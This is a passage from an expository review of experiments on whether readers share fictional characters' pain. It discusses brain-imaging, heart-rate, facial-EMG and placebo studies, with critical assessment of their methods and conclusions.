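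*The power of emotional valence* (Altmann, Bohrn and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on unpleasant stories in general. Half of its 80 very short stories came from a game called *black stories* and dealt with crimes, disasters and accidents. In the other half, people went about their business undisturbed. More negative stories came with more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporo-parietal junction (behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet) and other regions linked to mentalizing. Activity also rose in the left amygdala, a small structure that responds to emotionally important things. The design, including the label before each story, matches that of the experiment on fact and fiction that Ulrike Altmann and colleagues published in 2014, and the two papers probably draw on the same scans.

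In *Neurocognitive poetics*, Jacobs proposes the "fiction feeling hypothesis", which holds that emotional stories draw readers into empathy and immersion more than neutral stories do, for example by engaging the anterior insula and the middle cingulate. Altmann and colleagues found only indirect support for it. Neither region was among those that became more active as stories became more negative. During negative stories, however, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was more closely correlated with activity in several regions, including parts of the insula and the cingulate, than during neutral ones. The link with the anterior insula was stronger in readers who scored higher on a questionnaire about empathic concern. This result is promising, but it is a correlation among 24 people, and a general tendency to feel concern is different from feeling concern for the victim in a particular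 story.

The researchers also wanted to know why people enjoy unpleasant stories. Stories that were both negative and well liked were associated with more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers interpret as a sign that readers were making moral judgements about the characters. This is a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process, and other explanations are possible. For example, people may like a grim story for its intriguing plot, which gives them more to work out about what the characters are thinking.

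Here, too, the ratings came from a separate group, 32 people who said how negative each story seemed and how much they liked it. The readers in the scanner only had to remember whether the label had said "real" or "invented". Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that using separate raters limits their conclusions. They did so partly because rereading and rating 80 stories after the scan would have been tiring, and partly because liking can change when people read a text a second time.

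*The emotion potential of words and passages in reading Harry Potter* reports an fMRI experiment with 120 passages from J. K. Rowling's novels. Ratings of the emotional tone of individual words correlated with ratings of the passages in which they appeared, and with activity in brain regions associated with emotion, mentalizing and building a situation model. An association theorist would expect this, since each word is supposed to bring some feeling with it. But the result isn't decisive, because authors usually describe frightening scenes with frightening words. Stories like Bill's are better for separating the effect of the words from the effect of the events, since they describe terrible events in mostly ordinary language.

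### Compassion for the other side

Researchers have asked readers about their own feelings mainly to find out whether those feelings depend on who is suffering. One reason to expect this came from an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian viewers watched a needle go into someone's face. The viewers' insula and cingulate responded less when the face was of the other ethnicity.

In *Social cognition in members of conflict groups*, Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe (2012) had 49 Jewish Israelis, Arabs and South Americans living in or visiting the United States read stories about members of all three groups. After each story, participants rated how much compassion they felt, from 1 (none) to 4 (extreme). In one story, Amira, who lives in Syria, steps on a thumbtack that goes into her heel as far as the bone. In another, Ariel, who lives in a West Bank settlement, cuts his hand on a knife in soapy water.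 In a third, Khalil, who works for the Hamas government in Gaza, loses his job when he has almost saved enough for his son's birthday presents.

The compassion ratings measure empathic concern, so this experiment is more informative about readers' feelings than the earlier one. Before it began, Americans read versions of the stories with typical white American names and rated, among other things, how much compassion and discomfort they felt. They reported more compassion for emotional suffering than for physical pain (7.4 against 6.7 out of 9) and about equal discomfort. In the scanner, however, the insula and middle cingulate, parts of the shared pain network, again responded more to stories about physical pain. If insula activity measured how sorry readers felt, it should have been greater for stories about emotional suffering.

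Israelis and Arabs reported less compassion for each other than for their own side, even though they recognised how badly the other side was hurt. For physical pain, they rated their compassion 2.2 for the other side and 2.4 for their own. The gap was larger for emotional suffering, at 2.4 and 2.9. After the scan, they rated the physical pain of both sides' injuries at 6.1 out of 9 on average. They rated the other side's emotional suffering slightly lower than their own side's, but that difference could be due to chance. Readers who felt warmer towards one group in general also felt more compassion for its members in the stories, with a correlation of 0.64 for emotional suffering.

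In the 24 Israelis and Arabs with usable brain scans, neither the pain regions nor the mentalizing regions responded significantly more to the person's own side than to the other. The only difference was in a small area towards the back of the left side of the brain, which responded more to the other side's emotional suffering.

The results were the opposite for South Americans, with whom these readers were not in conflict. Israelis and Arabs reported as much compassion for them as for their own side, but their brains responded differently to the two groups. As Molenberghs and Louis (2018) summarise in *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction responded more to emotional suffering in the readers' own group than in the distant one, but showed no such difference for physical pain.

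One explanation is that people usually have more reason to know an enemy's state of mind than that of a stranger on another continent. They might then think hard about what an enemy feels without feeling sorry for them, and feel sorry for a distant stranger without thinking much about the stranger's state of mind. That would fit the distinction between mentalizing and empathic concern. But this explanation came after the results, and 24 readers are too few to show that the brain really responded the same way to both sides.

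The stories also differed in more than the characters' names. A reader who feels little for Ariel or Khalil may be reacting to the settlement or to Hamas, and might have felt more for an Israeli or a Palestinian with no such connection. The lower compassion could be partly a response to politics, even though the injury had nothing to do with politics. A single clause of background can alter how sorry a reader feels without changing their rating of the pain.

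### After fifteen minutes of hate speech

In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) tested whether reading hostile comments could change the response to stories about pain. They randomly assigned 30 young Poles to read one of two sets of online comments in the scanner. One set was hostile to Arab and Muslim migrants and talked of defending Europe "against the hordes". The other complained about politics, law and the economy, and was also bad-tempered but did not attack a minority. Between blocks of comments, everyone read stories about physical pain and painless versions of them, adapted from the American experiments. Each story appeared once with a Polish name and once with an Arab name.

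A photograph of the character's face appeared above every story to make the character's ethnicity obvious. The photographs may also have affected how readers responded to the pain.

Readers rated their empathy for the characters in pain at 3.23 out of 4 after reading hateful comments and 3.55 after reading other comments. This difference could easily be chance, as could the even smaller one between Polish and Arab characters. Painful stories engaged the insula and the anterior cingulate, and the comments made no reliable difference there. But in the right temporo-parietal junction, readers of the hateful comments showed less activity during painful stories than during painless ones, while readers of the other comments showed almost no difference. Because this happened for both Polish and Arab characters, Pluta and colleagues conclude that hate speech causes a general numbing that makes people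 less able to take anyone's perspective.

That conclusion is too strong. The experiment compared two groups of 15 people, and the readers' ratings showed no reliable numbing. More importantly, the 41 readers in the earlier American experiment showed the supposedly numbed pattern without reading any hate speech. Their right temporo-parietal junction also responded less to physical injuries than to the painless versions of the same scenes. Perhaps readers of a painless story think about what Joe is trying to do, and a broken ankle draws their attention away from that. Compared with the American readers, the Poles who read the hateful comments look normal, and the other group's response needs explaining.

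The lack of any bias against Arab characters is also weak evidence about empathy across a conflict. Pluta and colleagues point out that Poland and the Arab world have no history of war with each other, so for these readers Arabs were more a distant group than an enemy. The stories were also only about physical pain. Among Israelis and Arabs, the gap in compassion had been more than twice as wide for emotional suffering as for physical pain, so Polish readers might have shown a bias if the character had lost his job instead of cutting his finger.

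## What does the reader's body do?

Strong feelings usually involve the body as well as the brain, so researchers have also recorded people's hearts, sweat glands, breathing and faces while they read or listen. In 1977 and 1979, the psychologist Peter Lang published the best-known theory of why words can affect the body, to explain how imagining a feared thing can help cure a phobia.

Lang proposed that someone who fears spiders has a network of linked memories about what a spider looks like, what it means (danger, a bite) and how the body reacts to one (the heart races and the muscles tense for flight). Imagining a spider activates much of the same network as seeing one, so the body responds to some extent as if the spider were there. A text can supply any part of the network, so a script that gives only the spider's size and colour should affect a listener's heart less than one that also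 mentions a pounding heart.

### Scripts about the listener

Lang's scripts described bodily responses along with the situation, as in "your face is flushed as your muscles strain to continue the pace". *Emotional mental imagery as simulation of reality* (Ji, Burnett Heyes and colleagues, 2015) reviews the experiments that followed. Healthy people's hearts sped up more when they imagined frightening or angry scenes than when they imagined neutral ones. Their skin conductance rose more for exciting scenes, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Scenes of fear or action also made people breathe too fast, which lowered the carbon dioxide in their breath. The drop was larger in people who were good at forming mental images.

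Most of these experiments compared exciting scenes with dull ones, so they don't show that the phrases about the body made the difference. Lang and colleagues came closer to testing this around 1980, when they coached some volunteers to notice the details of an imagined scene and others to notice their own responses in it. The second group reacted more strongly to frightening scripts that described such responses. But coaching may have taught them to tense up or breathe faster on cue, which an ordinary reader of a novel has no reason to do.

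Lang also claimed that imagery sets off the body's responses and that thinking in words does not. One experiment tested this using the startle reflex, the blink that follows a sudden noise, which is stronger when a person is already afraid. Volunteers memorised pairs of sentences, one frightening and one neutral, and then heard noises while they recalled them. They blinked harder during the frightening sentences, and the difference was larger when they imagined the events happening to them than when they silently repeated the sentences or ignored them. Blackwell (2020), in *Emotional Mental Imagery*, describes a similar result for self-reported anxiety. People read short descriptions that began ambiguously and ended badly, and their anxiety rose more if they imagined the events than if they concentrated on the words. If Lang is right, people with aphantasia should have weaker bodily responses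 to stories.

In the 1980s the psychiatrist Roger Pitman and colleagues adapted the scripts for trauma survivors. They wrote a short script from each Vietnam veteran's own combat memories, played it to him and recorded his heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. Veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder generally responded more strongly than combat veterans without it, although a substantial minority of the patients did not. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a verbal description can cause a large bodily response. But these men had lived through the events described, and memories of trauma are unusual. Blackwell describes them as rich in sensory detail and, at their most extreme, as feeling like something happening now.

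With a script of this kind made from Bill's story, listeners would imagine their own foot slipping on the fence and their own leg hitting the picket. The volunteers in the startle experiment imagined the sentences as personal experiences, and those scanned for *The neural basis of narrative imagery* (Sabatinelli, Lang and colleagues, 2006) heard short scripts and then imagined themselves in them. So almost all of this extensive research concerns people's responses to their own danger or distress. It supports narrative empathy only if readers of a story about somebody else put themselves in that person's place, which many may not do.

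Lang's idea could still apply to fiction, since novelists often mention a character's pulse or breathing. Martínez notes in *Imagining emotions in storyworlds* that researchers have paid little attention to such passages. Researchers could easily test Lang's idea by adding a sentence about Bill's pounding heart to half the copies of his story.

### Listening to a story about somebody else

In 2011 Mikkel Wallentin and colleagues studied responses to a recording of *The Ugly Duckling*, in which other animals torment a young bird. According to OnFiction (2011), one group of students rated how positive or negative, and how intense, their own emotion was at each sentence. A second group heard the story in a brain scanner while the researchers recorded their heartbeats. At sentences where the first group had reported more intense feelings, the second group's heart rates changed, as did activity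 in the amygdala and part of the thalamus.

These raters reported their own emotions, unlike the people who rated Bill's pain, so the experiment connects feeling with bodily response more directly. But the heartbeats came from different people. The intensity ratings also cover both joy at the duckling's transformation and pity for it in the farmyard.

A related study, *Action speaks louder than words* (2013), found that people who scored higher on an empathy test generally felt more intense emotion while listening to a narrative. Their scores predicted intensity in passages about social interaction, but not in the passages that listeners overall found most intense, which described physical threats. Perhaps almost anyone reacts to a threat of injury, whereas only some people react to a snub. The result could also be a ceiling effect. If everyone rates a passage near the top of the scale, there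 is little variation for a personality test to explain.

Pérez, Madsen and colleagues (2021), in *Conscious processing of narrative stimuli synchronizes heart rate between individuals*, tested whether the same story makes different people's hearts speed up and slow down at the same moments. They played 27 people 16 one-minute extracts from an audiobook of Jules Verne's *20,000 Leagues Under the Sea*. In 17 of them, heart-rate changes matched those of the other listeners better than chance would predict.

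The other experiments suggest that the synchrony came from attention to the story rather than shared emotion. In the second, 27 people watched instructional videos, and their hearts synchronised too. When they watched the videos again while silently counting backwards in sevens, the synchrony fell in all but one of them. They always watched attentively first, so boredom could have contributed to the fall, but the third experiment varied the order. In it, 21 people heard children's stories, either attentively or while counting tones. Thirteen were in synchrony when they paid attention, and none when they were counting. Among the attentive listeners, those whose hearts were more closely synchronised with the others' also remembered more of the story, with a correlation of 0.56.

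Heart-rate synchrony therefore seems to measure attention to the same words at the same time. Synchronised breathing did not explain the heart-rate synchrony. Attention is probably necessary for narrative empathy, but a person can also pay close attention to a video about something unemotional.

In *Emotional speech synchronizes brains across listeners*, other listeners rated how a story made them feel as it went on, and the researchers compared the ratings with heart rate and breathing. The correlations were modest. The less pleasant listeners' feelings were, the faster their hearts beat (*r* = −0.24) and the faster they breathed (*r* = −0.32). Pleasantness therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in heart rate and 10% in breathing. How aroused listeners felt was related to their breathing but not to their heart rate.

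In *Tracking Emotional Shifts During Story Reception*, Schmidt, Winkler and colleagues (2023) played 31 people a neutral text about apples, then two of three stories each. In the tragedy, the narrator watches his classmates on a school trip mock a boy he once tried to befriend, whom they call an idiot. In the thriller, a man with a hammer attacks a passenger on an otherwise empty tram. The third story is about scientists who save a population of bees. The listeners' skin conductance and heart activity corresponded to the structure of the stories, particularly the climax. Since a climax is tense in any genre, these responses could come from suspense as easily as from pity.

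Evidence from pupils and chills has the same problem. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with emotion, so a hard sentence can have the same effect as a sad one. People get chills and goosebumps from beautiful passages that involve no suffering, and in experiments on poetry the chills tended to come at the ends of lines and stanzas, which suggests that the poem's form helps cause them. Tears seem more specific to suffering, but readers also cry at reunions.

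### Mark and the puddle

A group in Utrecht ran four experiments, with 242 readers in total, to test why readers frown at a character's misfortune. The group used facial EMG to record activity in the frowning muscle. The readers were students or other young adults, mostly women.

For the first experiment in *Emotion in Stories*, 't Hart, Struiksma and colleagues (2018) wrote 64 short stories in Dutch. In one of them, Mark is driving through heavy rain towards a giant puddle, with a pedestrian on the pavement beside it. He either slows down to avoid splashing the pedestrian or accelerates on purpose to soak them. Later, on the motorway, he notices that he has almost no petrol. He is either happy because he spots a petrol station straight away or frustrated because there isn't one and he ends up stuck at the roadside.

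Sixty people read the stories while electrodes recorded the activity of their frowning muscles. The researchers expressed this activity as a percentage of its level just before each story, when the reader was looking at a picture of a forest. The activity was 29 percentage points higher when a character behaved badly than when he behaved well. Readers started to frown within a second.

If readers frown only because of embodied simulation, in which they understand "frustrated" by partly re-creating frustration, they should frown when Mark runs out of petrol whether or not he soaked the pedestrian. If frowning expresses only their moral judgement, they should frown when the considerate Mark runs out but relax when the inconsiderate Mark does, because he deserves it. They should also frown when the inconsiderate Mark finds petrol.

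The results fitted neither prediction. Readers frowned 21 points more at bad luck than at good luck when the character was considerate, but there was almost no difference when the character was inconsiderate. The researchers concluded that simulation and judgement both control the muscle. Both make the reader frown when a good person suffers. When a bad person suffers, simulating his frustration tightens the muscle, but satisfaction at his getting what he deserves relaxes it by about the same amount.

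An explanation that relies on two unobserved forces cancelling out needs independent support. A simpler possibility is that the reader stops caring about Mark once he has soaked somebody, so neither his good luck nor his bad luck has much effect. The later experiments help to decide between these explanations.

### Does the bad character get what he deserves?

The second experiment, *Tracking Affective Language Comprehension* ('t Hart, Struiksma and colleagues, 2019), showed 60 new readers the key sentence in pieces ("Mark", "is", "frustrated") to see when their faces responded. The third, *Reading About Us and Them* (2021), replaced the stories with labels, such as "a really bad person" beneath a silhouette. The most recent, *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language* (Kloostra, Beulen and colleagues, 2026), restored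 the stories and had readers rate each character's behaviour immediately after the good or bad deed.

The table shows how much more readers frowned at a character's negative emotion than at a positive one, in percentage points of resting activity. The first row covers the whole sentence about what happened to the character. The second covers the neutral phrase just after the emotion word, and the last two cover the emotion word itself.

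| Experiment | Readers | Good character | Bad character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 't Hart and colleagues, 2018 | 60 | 21 | −1 |
| 't Hart and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | 19 | 0 |
| *Reading About Us and Them* | 62 | 14 | 1 |
| Kloostra and colleagues | 60 | 23 | 11 |

The first three experiments agree closely, which is reassuring in a field with many failed replications, but the same group ran all three. The response to a good character also grew when the story explained the emotion. In the 2019 experiment, the difference reached 42 points once readers learned why Mark was happy or frustrated. For a bad character, the difference was 8 points, which could be chance.

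The 2021 experiment also tested whether readers respond less to outsiders in general. Every participant took a bogus personality test, was told they were "type P" and wore a P badge. They then read about characters of type P and type O. Readers said they felt less similar to the type O characters, but frowned just as much at those characters' misfortunes (12 points for type O, 10 for type P). Arbitrary group membership therefore seems to affect readers' frowning much less than whether they think a character is a bad person.

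Real groups may be different. Kloostra and colleagues describe an Italian experiment in which readers frowned more at a politician's frown than at a smile when the politician was on their own side, but not when he was on the other side. Political opponents often think each other immoral, so this finding is consistent with the result for bad characters. It also resembles the lower compassion that Israelis and Arabs reported for each other, although neither result shows what the other group of readers would have done.

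Kloostra and colleagues designed the 2026 experiment to make moral judgement stronger. If moral judgement is separate from simulation and works against it, strengthening it should reverse the usual pattern for bad characters, so that readers frown more when the inconsiderate Mark is happy than when he is frustrated. The researchers predicted this reversal but did not find it. Readers frowned 11 points more at a bad character's frustration than at his happiness, the same pattern as for a good character but weaker.

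Afterwards, the readers rated how fair each ending was on a seven-point scale. They rated bad endings 2.9 points fairer than good ones for bad characters, and 3.5 points less fair for good characters. They had frowned when the inconsiderate Mark was frustrated, even though they judged it fair that he got stuck.

Kloostra and colleagues suggest that readers may feel some empathy even for a person who behaves badly, that they may wait to learn why Mark is frustrated before deciding whether he deserves it, or that stopping to rate his behaviour may have taken them out of the story. All three are plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if any of them can be used to defend it. The simpler explanation, that readers care less about a bad person but don't stop caring entirely, accounts for 11 points as easily as for none.

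The best evidence against the simpler explanation is an exploratory result from the same experiment. Once the story explained the character's emotion, readers who most strongly agreed with statements such as "it's unfair if something good happens to a bad person" did frown more at a bad character's good luck than at his bad luck, which indifference can't explain. But the result depends on a home-made questionnaire, so someone needs to repeat it.

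The 2018 experiment also complicates the use of frowning as a measure of empathy. Readers who said they tend to share other people's emotions frowned more when something bad happened to a good character, as one would expect. But they also frowned more when a bad character had good luck, and when a character did something wrong. Since the bad character was happy, readers who frowned at his luck can't have been sharing his emotion.

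Running out of petrol is also a mild punishment. A reader who thinks it fair that the inconsiderate Mark spends an hour at the roadside might be horrified if he crashed and lost a leg, because nobody deserves that for splashing a pedestrian. Simulation and judgement would then no longer conflict, and readers should frown at his injury much as they would at Bill's. Experiments on frustration can't show how severe a disliked character's suffering must be before satisfaction turns into pity.

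### Small responses and large ratings

Three of the experiments used the same passages, in which Mark either slows down or soaks the pedestrian, but the difference in frowning between the two passages was 29 points in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 50 in 2026. The direction of the difference is reliable, but its size is hard to estimate. Readers also frowned more at what Mark did than at what happened to him. In 2018, when both passages stayed on the screen for five seconds, his wrongdoing made a difference of 29 points and his bad luck 21. Frowning may be at least as sensitive to blame as to suffering.

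Readers' comments on a story are also only loosely related to their physical responses. In Kloostra's experiment, readers tended to frown more at character behaviour they rated lower, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in frowning.

The gap was even wider in *Effects of Emotional Context on Memory for Details*, in which 61 people saw stories told with pictures. They rated the negative stories far more arousing than the neutral ones (7.0 against 2.9), and the average difference was about five times the spread of the ratings. Their hearts slowed slightly more during the negative stories (*f* = 0.13), and their skin conductance did not differ reliably. If anything, the pictures should have made the stories more moving than words alone.

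Two explanations are possible. People may recognise that a story is meant to be upsetting and rate it accordingly, without being very upset. Or they may be upset in a way that barely changes heart rate or skin conductance, especially if they are sad rather than frightened. Ji and colleagues note that these measures suit only strong, arousing emotions such as fear, anger and elation. Quiet sorrow for Zack, the boy with incurable cancer, might not change either one, so a flat recording is poor evidence that a reader felt nothing.

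A large response isn't much easier to interpret, because different kinds of distress affect heart rate differently. According to *Long-term modulation of cardiac activity induced by inhibitory control over emotional memories*, fear usually speeds up the heart. Sadness speeds it up when people cry and slows it down when they don't. Disgust at contamination tends to speed it up, but disgust at mutilation tends to slow it down, perhaps because this would limit blood loss. Fear doesn't always produce a clear change in heart rate, either. In *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2019), viewers' heart rates did not differ significantly between film clips that were frightening, angry or neutral.

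Bill's story contains both a frightened child and a mutilated leg. A reader who shares the child's fright might have a faster pulse, and one who is repelled by the wound might have a slower one. Averaging their pulse rates could make it look as if neither had reacted.

No pattern of sweating, heartbeat or frowning is specific to pain. Skin conductance usually rises when people are hurt, and also when they hear about the man with the hammer walking down the tram towards the passenger, before he has hurt anyone.

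## Does overlapping brain activity mean that the reader shares the pain?

Readers sweat and frown at many kinds of story, so neither response can show that a reader has caught any of Bill's pain in particular. Brain scans look more promising, because many researchers have taken the overlap in the shared pain network as evidence that we share other people's pain. Applied to a reader, the argument runs:

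1. The anterior insula and middle cingulate become active when people are in pain.
2. They also become active when people read about someone else in pain.
3. A region that is active in two situations is doing the same thing in both.
4. What these regions do when people are in pain is produce part of the pain, chiefly its unpleasantness.
5. So people who read about someone in pain feel part of that pain.

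Hardly anyone disputes the claim about people's own pain. Fallon and colleagues drew on 180 scanning studies in which 2,605 healthy people received painful stimuli, and found clear activity in both regions. The evidence for the claim about reading is weaker. Bruneau and colleagues found more insula activity for stories about injuries than for painless versions, but the responses were small. Borelli and colleagues found little overlap between the brain activity for real pain and for words describing physical pain. The most doubtful steps are inferring that the same activity means the same process, and that this process is pain.

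### What else these regions do

Concluding that readers are in pain because their insula is active is a reverse inference. Its reliability depends on how often the insula is active without pain as well as with it. In an invented example, 10 of 100 experiments involve pain, and the insula is active in 9 of those 10 and in 27 of the other 90. Only 9 of the 36 experiments with insula activity, or a quarter, then involve pain, even though the insula is active in 9 of the 10 experiments that do involve pain.

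The overlapping regions seem to respond to much more than pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate were among the most frequently active regions across all kinds of task. (Pain researchers use "dorsal anterior cingulate" and "middle cingulate" for much the same area.) Cells in the cingulate also respond to attention, movement and the expectation of a reward, and only a small minority respond to pain. Even people born unable to feel pain can show activity in parts of the cingulate that usually respond to it.

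Another analysis of the same database linked the cingulate to pain more strongly than to other topics. If that is right, cingulate activity is some evidence of pain, but not enough by itself to establish it.

An experiment in *What Are You Feeling?* shows that this activity can occur even when nobody is in pain. Participants looked at photographs of needles entering hands. They knew that some of the hands were numb and that the needle was only taking a tissue sample. They rated these procedures as almost painless but still fairly unpleasant, and much of their pain network responded anyway. Since the patients with numb hands had no pain to share, the participants were probably reacting to the sight of a needle going through skin. Similarly, a reader who winces at Bill's picket may be reacting to the thought of a picket going through a leg, whatever Bill feels.

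### How one region can hold two patterns

Each voxel in a scan contains thousands of nerve cells, and a region such as the insula contains hundreds of voxels. A standard analysis smooths neighbouring voxels together and tests whether activity in the area went up, so it can miss differences in which voxels became more active.

Imagine a region of only four voxels. When someone burns their hand, the voxels' activity is 4, 1, 3 and 0. When they see another person burn theirs, it is 1, 4, 0 and 3. The average is 2 both times, so the region seems to respond identically, but the two voxels that respond most in one case respond least in the other.

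Pattern analysis uses this information by giving each voxel a weight, multiplying its activity by the weight and adding up the results. With weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the total is 6 for the person's own burn and −6 for the other person's. In practice, a computer finds the weights from some people's scans and ratings, and researchers test them on other people's scans. In a common test, they take two scans from one person, such as one during strong pain and one during mild pain, and check whether the stronger pain has the higher total. Guessing would be right half the time.

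Krishnan and colleagues scanned 28 people in two sessions. In one, a device heated their forearm or foot to 46, 47 or 48°C for 11 seconds at a time, and they rated the pain. In the other, they looked at photographs of mild, medium and severe injuries to other people's hands and feet. The researchers told them to imagine each injury happening to their own body and to rate how much pain they might feel.

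To measure felt pain, the researchers used the Neurologic Pain Signature, a set of weights from earlier work. It correctly ordered the strongest and weakest heat in all 28 people, but the worst and mildest pictured injuries in only 32% of them, which is no better than guessing. They then found new weights for the pictures. These correctly ordered the pictures for everyone, but the heat for only 64% of people, which could also be chance.

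Krishnan and colleagues found the usual overlap in the insula and cingulate in a standard analysis. But within those overlapping areas, the weights for felt and seen pain were negatively correlated (−0.31 in the insula and −0.41 in the cingulate). The best predictors of seen pain were mostly outside the overlap, in areas associated with mentalizing, such as the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction.

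This is a serious problem for the claim that the same activity means the same process. But the participants had rated how much an injury *would* hurt, and a person can answer that calmly, as the people who rated Bill's story may have done. The pattern for pictures may therefore reflect a judgement of severity more than a feeling. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, which looked for the best predictor of each kind of pain separately, is not the most sensitive way to find what the two have in common.

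### A larger study with a different answer

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, scanned 238 people whose only task was to look attentively at pictures. Some pictures showed limbs being injured and others showed faces in pain, with harmless pictures of limbs and neutral faces for comparison. The researchers wanted to know whether brain responses to the two kinds of pain have anything in common.

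The patterns of brain activity evoked by pictures of injured limbs and painful faces partly overlap. Weights derived from the injured limbs distinguished painful from harmless limb pictures 96% of the time, and painful from neutral faces 69% of the time. Weights derived from the faces were correct 88% of the time for faces and 78% of the time for limbs. The region that contributed most consistently to both was the middle part of the insula, behind the anterior part that researchers usually focus on.

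Zhou and colleagues then combined the two into a general pattern for seen pain and applied it to scans of another group taken during painful heat. The pattern ranked high heat above low heat 94% of the time, which directly conflicts with the earlier result.

| Pattern | Source of the weights | Correct for own pain (high against low heat) | Correct for others' pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, felt pain | Painful heat | 100% | 32% (severe against mild injuries) |
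| Krishnan and colleagues, seen pain | Pictures of injuries | 64% | 100% (severe against mild injuries) |
| Zhou and colleagues, seen pain | Pictures of injuries and faces | 94% | 91% (painful against harmless pictures) |

General unpleasantness doesn't explain the 94% well. When the same participants saw upsetting pictures without any pain in them, the general pattern distinguished these from neutral pictures only 59% of the time. A pattern the researchers derived from the upsetting pictures did not reliably predict how much the heat hurt. So the general pattern seems to capture something closer to pain than to upset.

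The two patterns for seen pain are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), although Tor Wager was an author of both studies. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the instructions, because one group had to rate the pictures while the other only looked at them. The studies also made different comparisons. Zhou's pattern separates injuries from harmless scenes, while the earlier one was meant to track how bad an injury is, and a pattern that does the first need not do the second. Zhou's larger sample makes that result more trustworthy as a description of what people do when they look at pictures of pain. But it doesn't explain why the Neurologic Pain Signature, the best-tested pattern for felt pain, didn't respond to pictures of worse injuries.

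Both studies used photographs, and the meta-analysis by Fallon and colleagues included only studies that used visual images, such as needles entering hands. It found that feeling pain and seeing another's pain both engage the anterior insula, the middle cingulate, the supramarginal gyrus and part of the frontal lobe. Feeling pain was more likely to engage the posterior insula and the areas for touch. Seeing pain was more likely to engage parts of the supramarginal gyrus and an area towards the back of the brain that responds to the sight of bodies, which a reader doesn't see. Fallon and colleagues warn that their method, which pools the locations of peak activity from many papers, can establish that two states use the same places in the brain but not that they use them in the same way.

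A test with text would be fairly easy because the weights of the Neurologic Pain Signature already exist. Researchers could apply them to scans of people reading about Bill's injury and about the painless version of his walk along the fence. A higher weighted total for the injury version would be much better evidence of shared pain than activity in the insula.

### Changing one kind of pain to see if the other changes

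Brain scans show only which activity accompanies an experience. If reading about pain and being in pain use the same process, a change in one should affect the other.

Ritter, Franz and colleagues (2019), in *How words impact on pain*, showed seventeen people an adjective for 0.7 seconds on each trial and, on half the trials, followed it with an electric shock to a fingertip. The adjectives were neutral, related to pain, or negative but unrelated to pain, and the researchers matched the last two kinds for unpleasantness and arousal. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the stronger shocks 2.76 after neutral words, 2.97 after negative words and 3.22 after pain words. The weaker shocks felt much the same after all three kinds of word.

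About half of the effect of pain words therefore also occurred with other unpleasant words, which fits a general mechanism in which even a brief bad mood makes pain worse. Ritter and colleagues argue that the rest is specific to pain, and they found more activity in brain areas for movement and touch when a shock followed a pain word than when it followed a negative word. But the extra 0.18 points are weak evidence, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Raters had also given the pain words only 3.1 out of 10 for how strongly they related to pain. Nobody else was hurt in this experiment, so it shows at most that words can affect the pain system, not that readers share a character's pain.

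The most direct test reduced people's own pain and measured the effect on their empathy (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015, *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*). A doctor gave half the participants a pill with no drug in it and described it as an expensive and highly effective painkiller. The researchers then secretly weakened a few shocks so that the pill seemed to be working. In the scanner, participants received painful and painless shocks to the hand, or saw signals that another person in the room was receiving them. That person was an actor who received no shocks. The participants knew that the other person had not taken the pill.

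The analysis covered 102 people. Those who had taken the pill rated their own pain about 0.8 of a standard deviation lower than those who had not. They also rated the other person's pain lower (0.5) and found it less unpleasant to witness (0.4). Their left anterior insula and middle cingulate were less active, both when they received shocks and when the other person did.

In a second experiment, all 50 participants believed they had taken a painkiller, but half also received naltrexone. This drug blocks the body's own opioids, which help produce placebo pain relief. Those who took it reported more pain, rated the other person's pain higher and found it more unpleasant to witness.

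Rütgen and colleagues offer this as a reply to sceptics about overlap. They accept that activity in the same region needn't mean the same process, and that no method of analysing scans can fully solve the problem. But they argue that if the two processes were separate and only happened to be close together in the insula, a pill that people took for their own pain should not have changed how they responded to someone else's. They claim only a "partial equivalence", limited to the unpleasant side of pain.

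The reply is good, but it leaves another explanation open. The participants had felt the shocks themselves. If a shock seemed mild to them, they may have assumed that it was mild for the other person too, and so been less upset. People often judge others by themselves, even when they know that the other person's situation is different. Doing so would be mentalizing from their own experience, without re-using the pain system. Naltrexone doesn't rule this out, because restoring people's own pain would also restore the basis for their judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the drug may have worked indirectly in some such way. They also left out ten people whose pain the pill had not reduced, so the remaining placebo group was probably more suggestible than the comparison group.

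### How well the placebo result has held up

Later experiments support an effect on unpleasantness better than an effect on anything more specific.

In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) gave 45 people a placebo treatment for one hand only and showed them pictures of other people's left and right hands in pain. If empathy re-used the sensory side of pain, the treatment should have had more effect when the injured hand matched the treated one. They found that empathy fell generally, with no difference between matching and non-matching hands. But in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a sensory area, while people looked at pictures of pain.

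*ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* did not reproduce the drop in ratings of the other person's pain, but it reported a small drop in how unpleasant people found that pain.

Some of the effect may still be specific to pain. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, found that a placebo painkiller also made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, both for the person touched and for the person empathizing. But blocking opioids, which had undone the placebo's effect on pain, did not undo its effect on touch.

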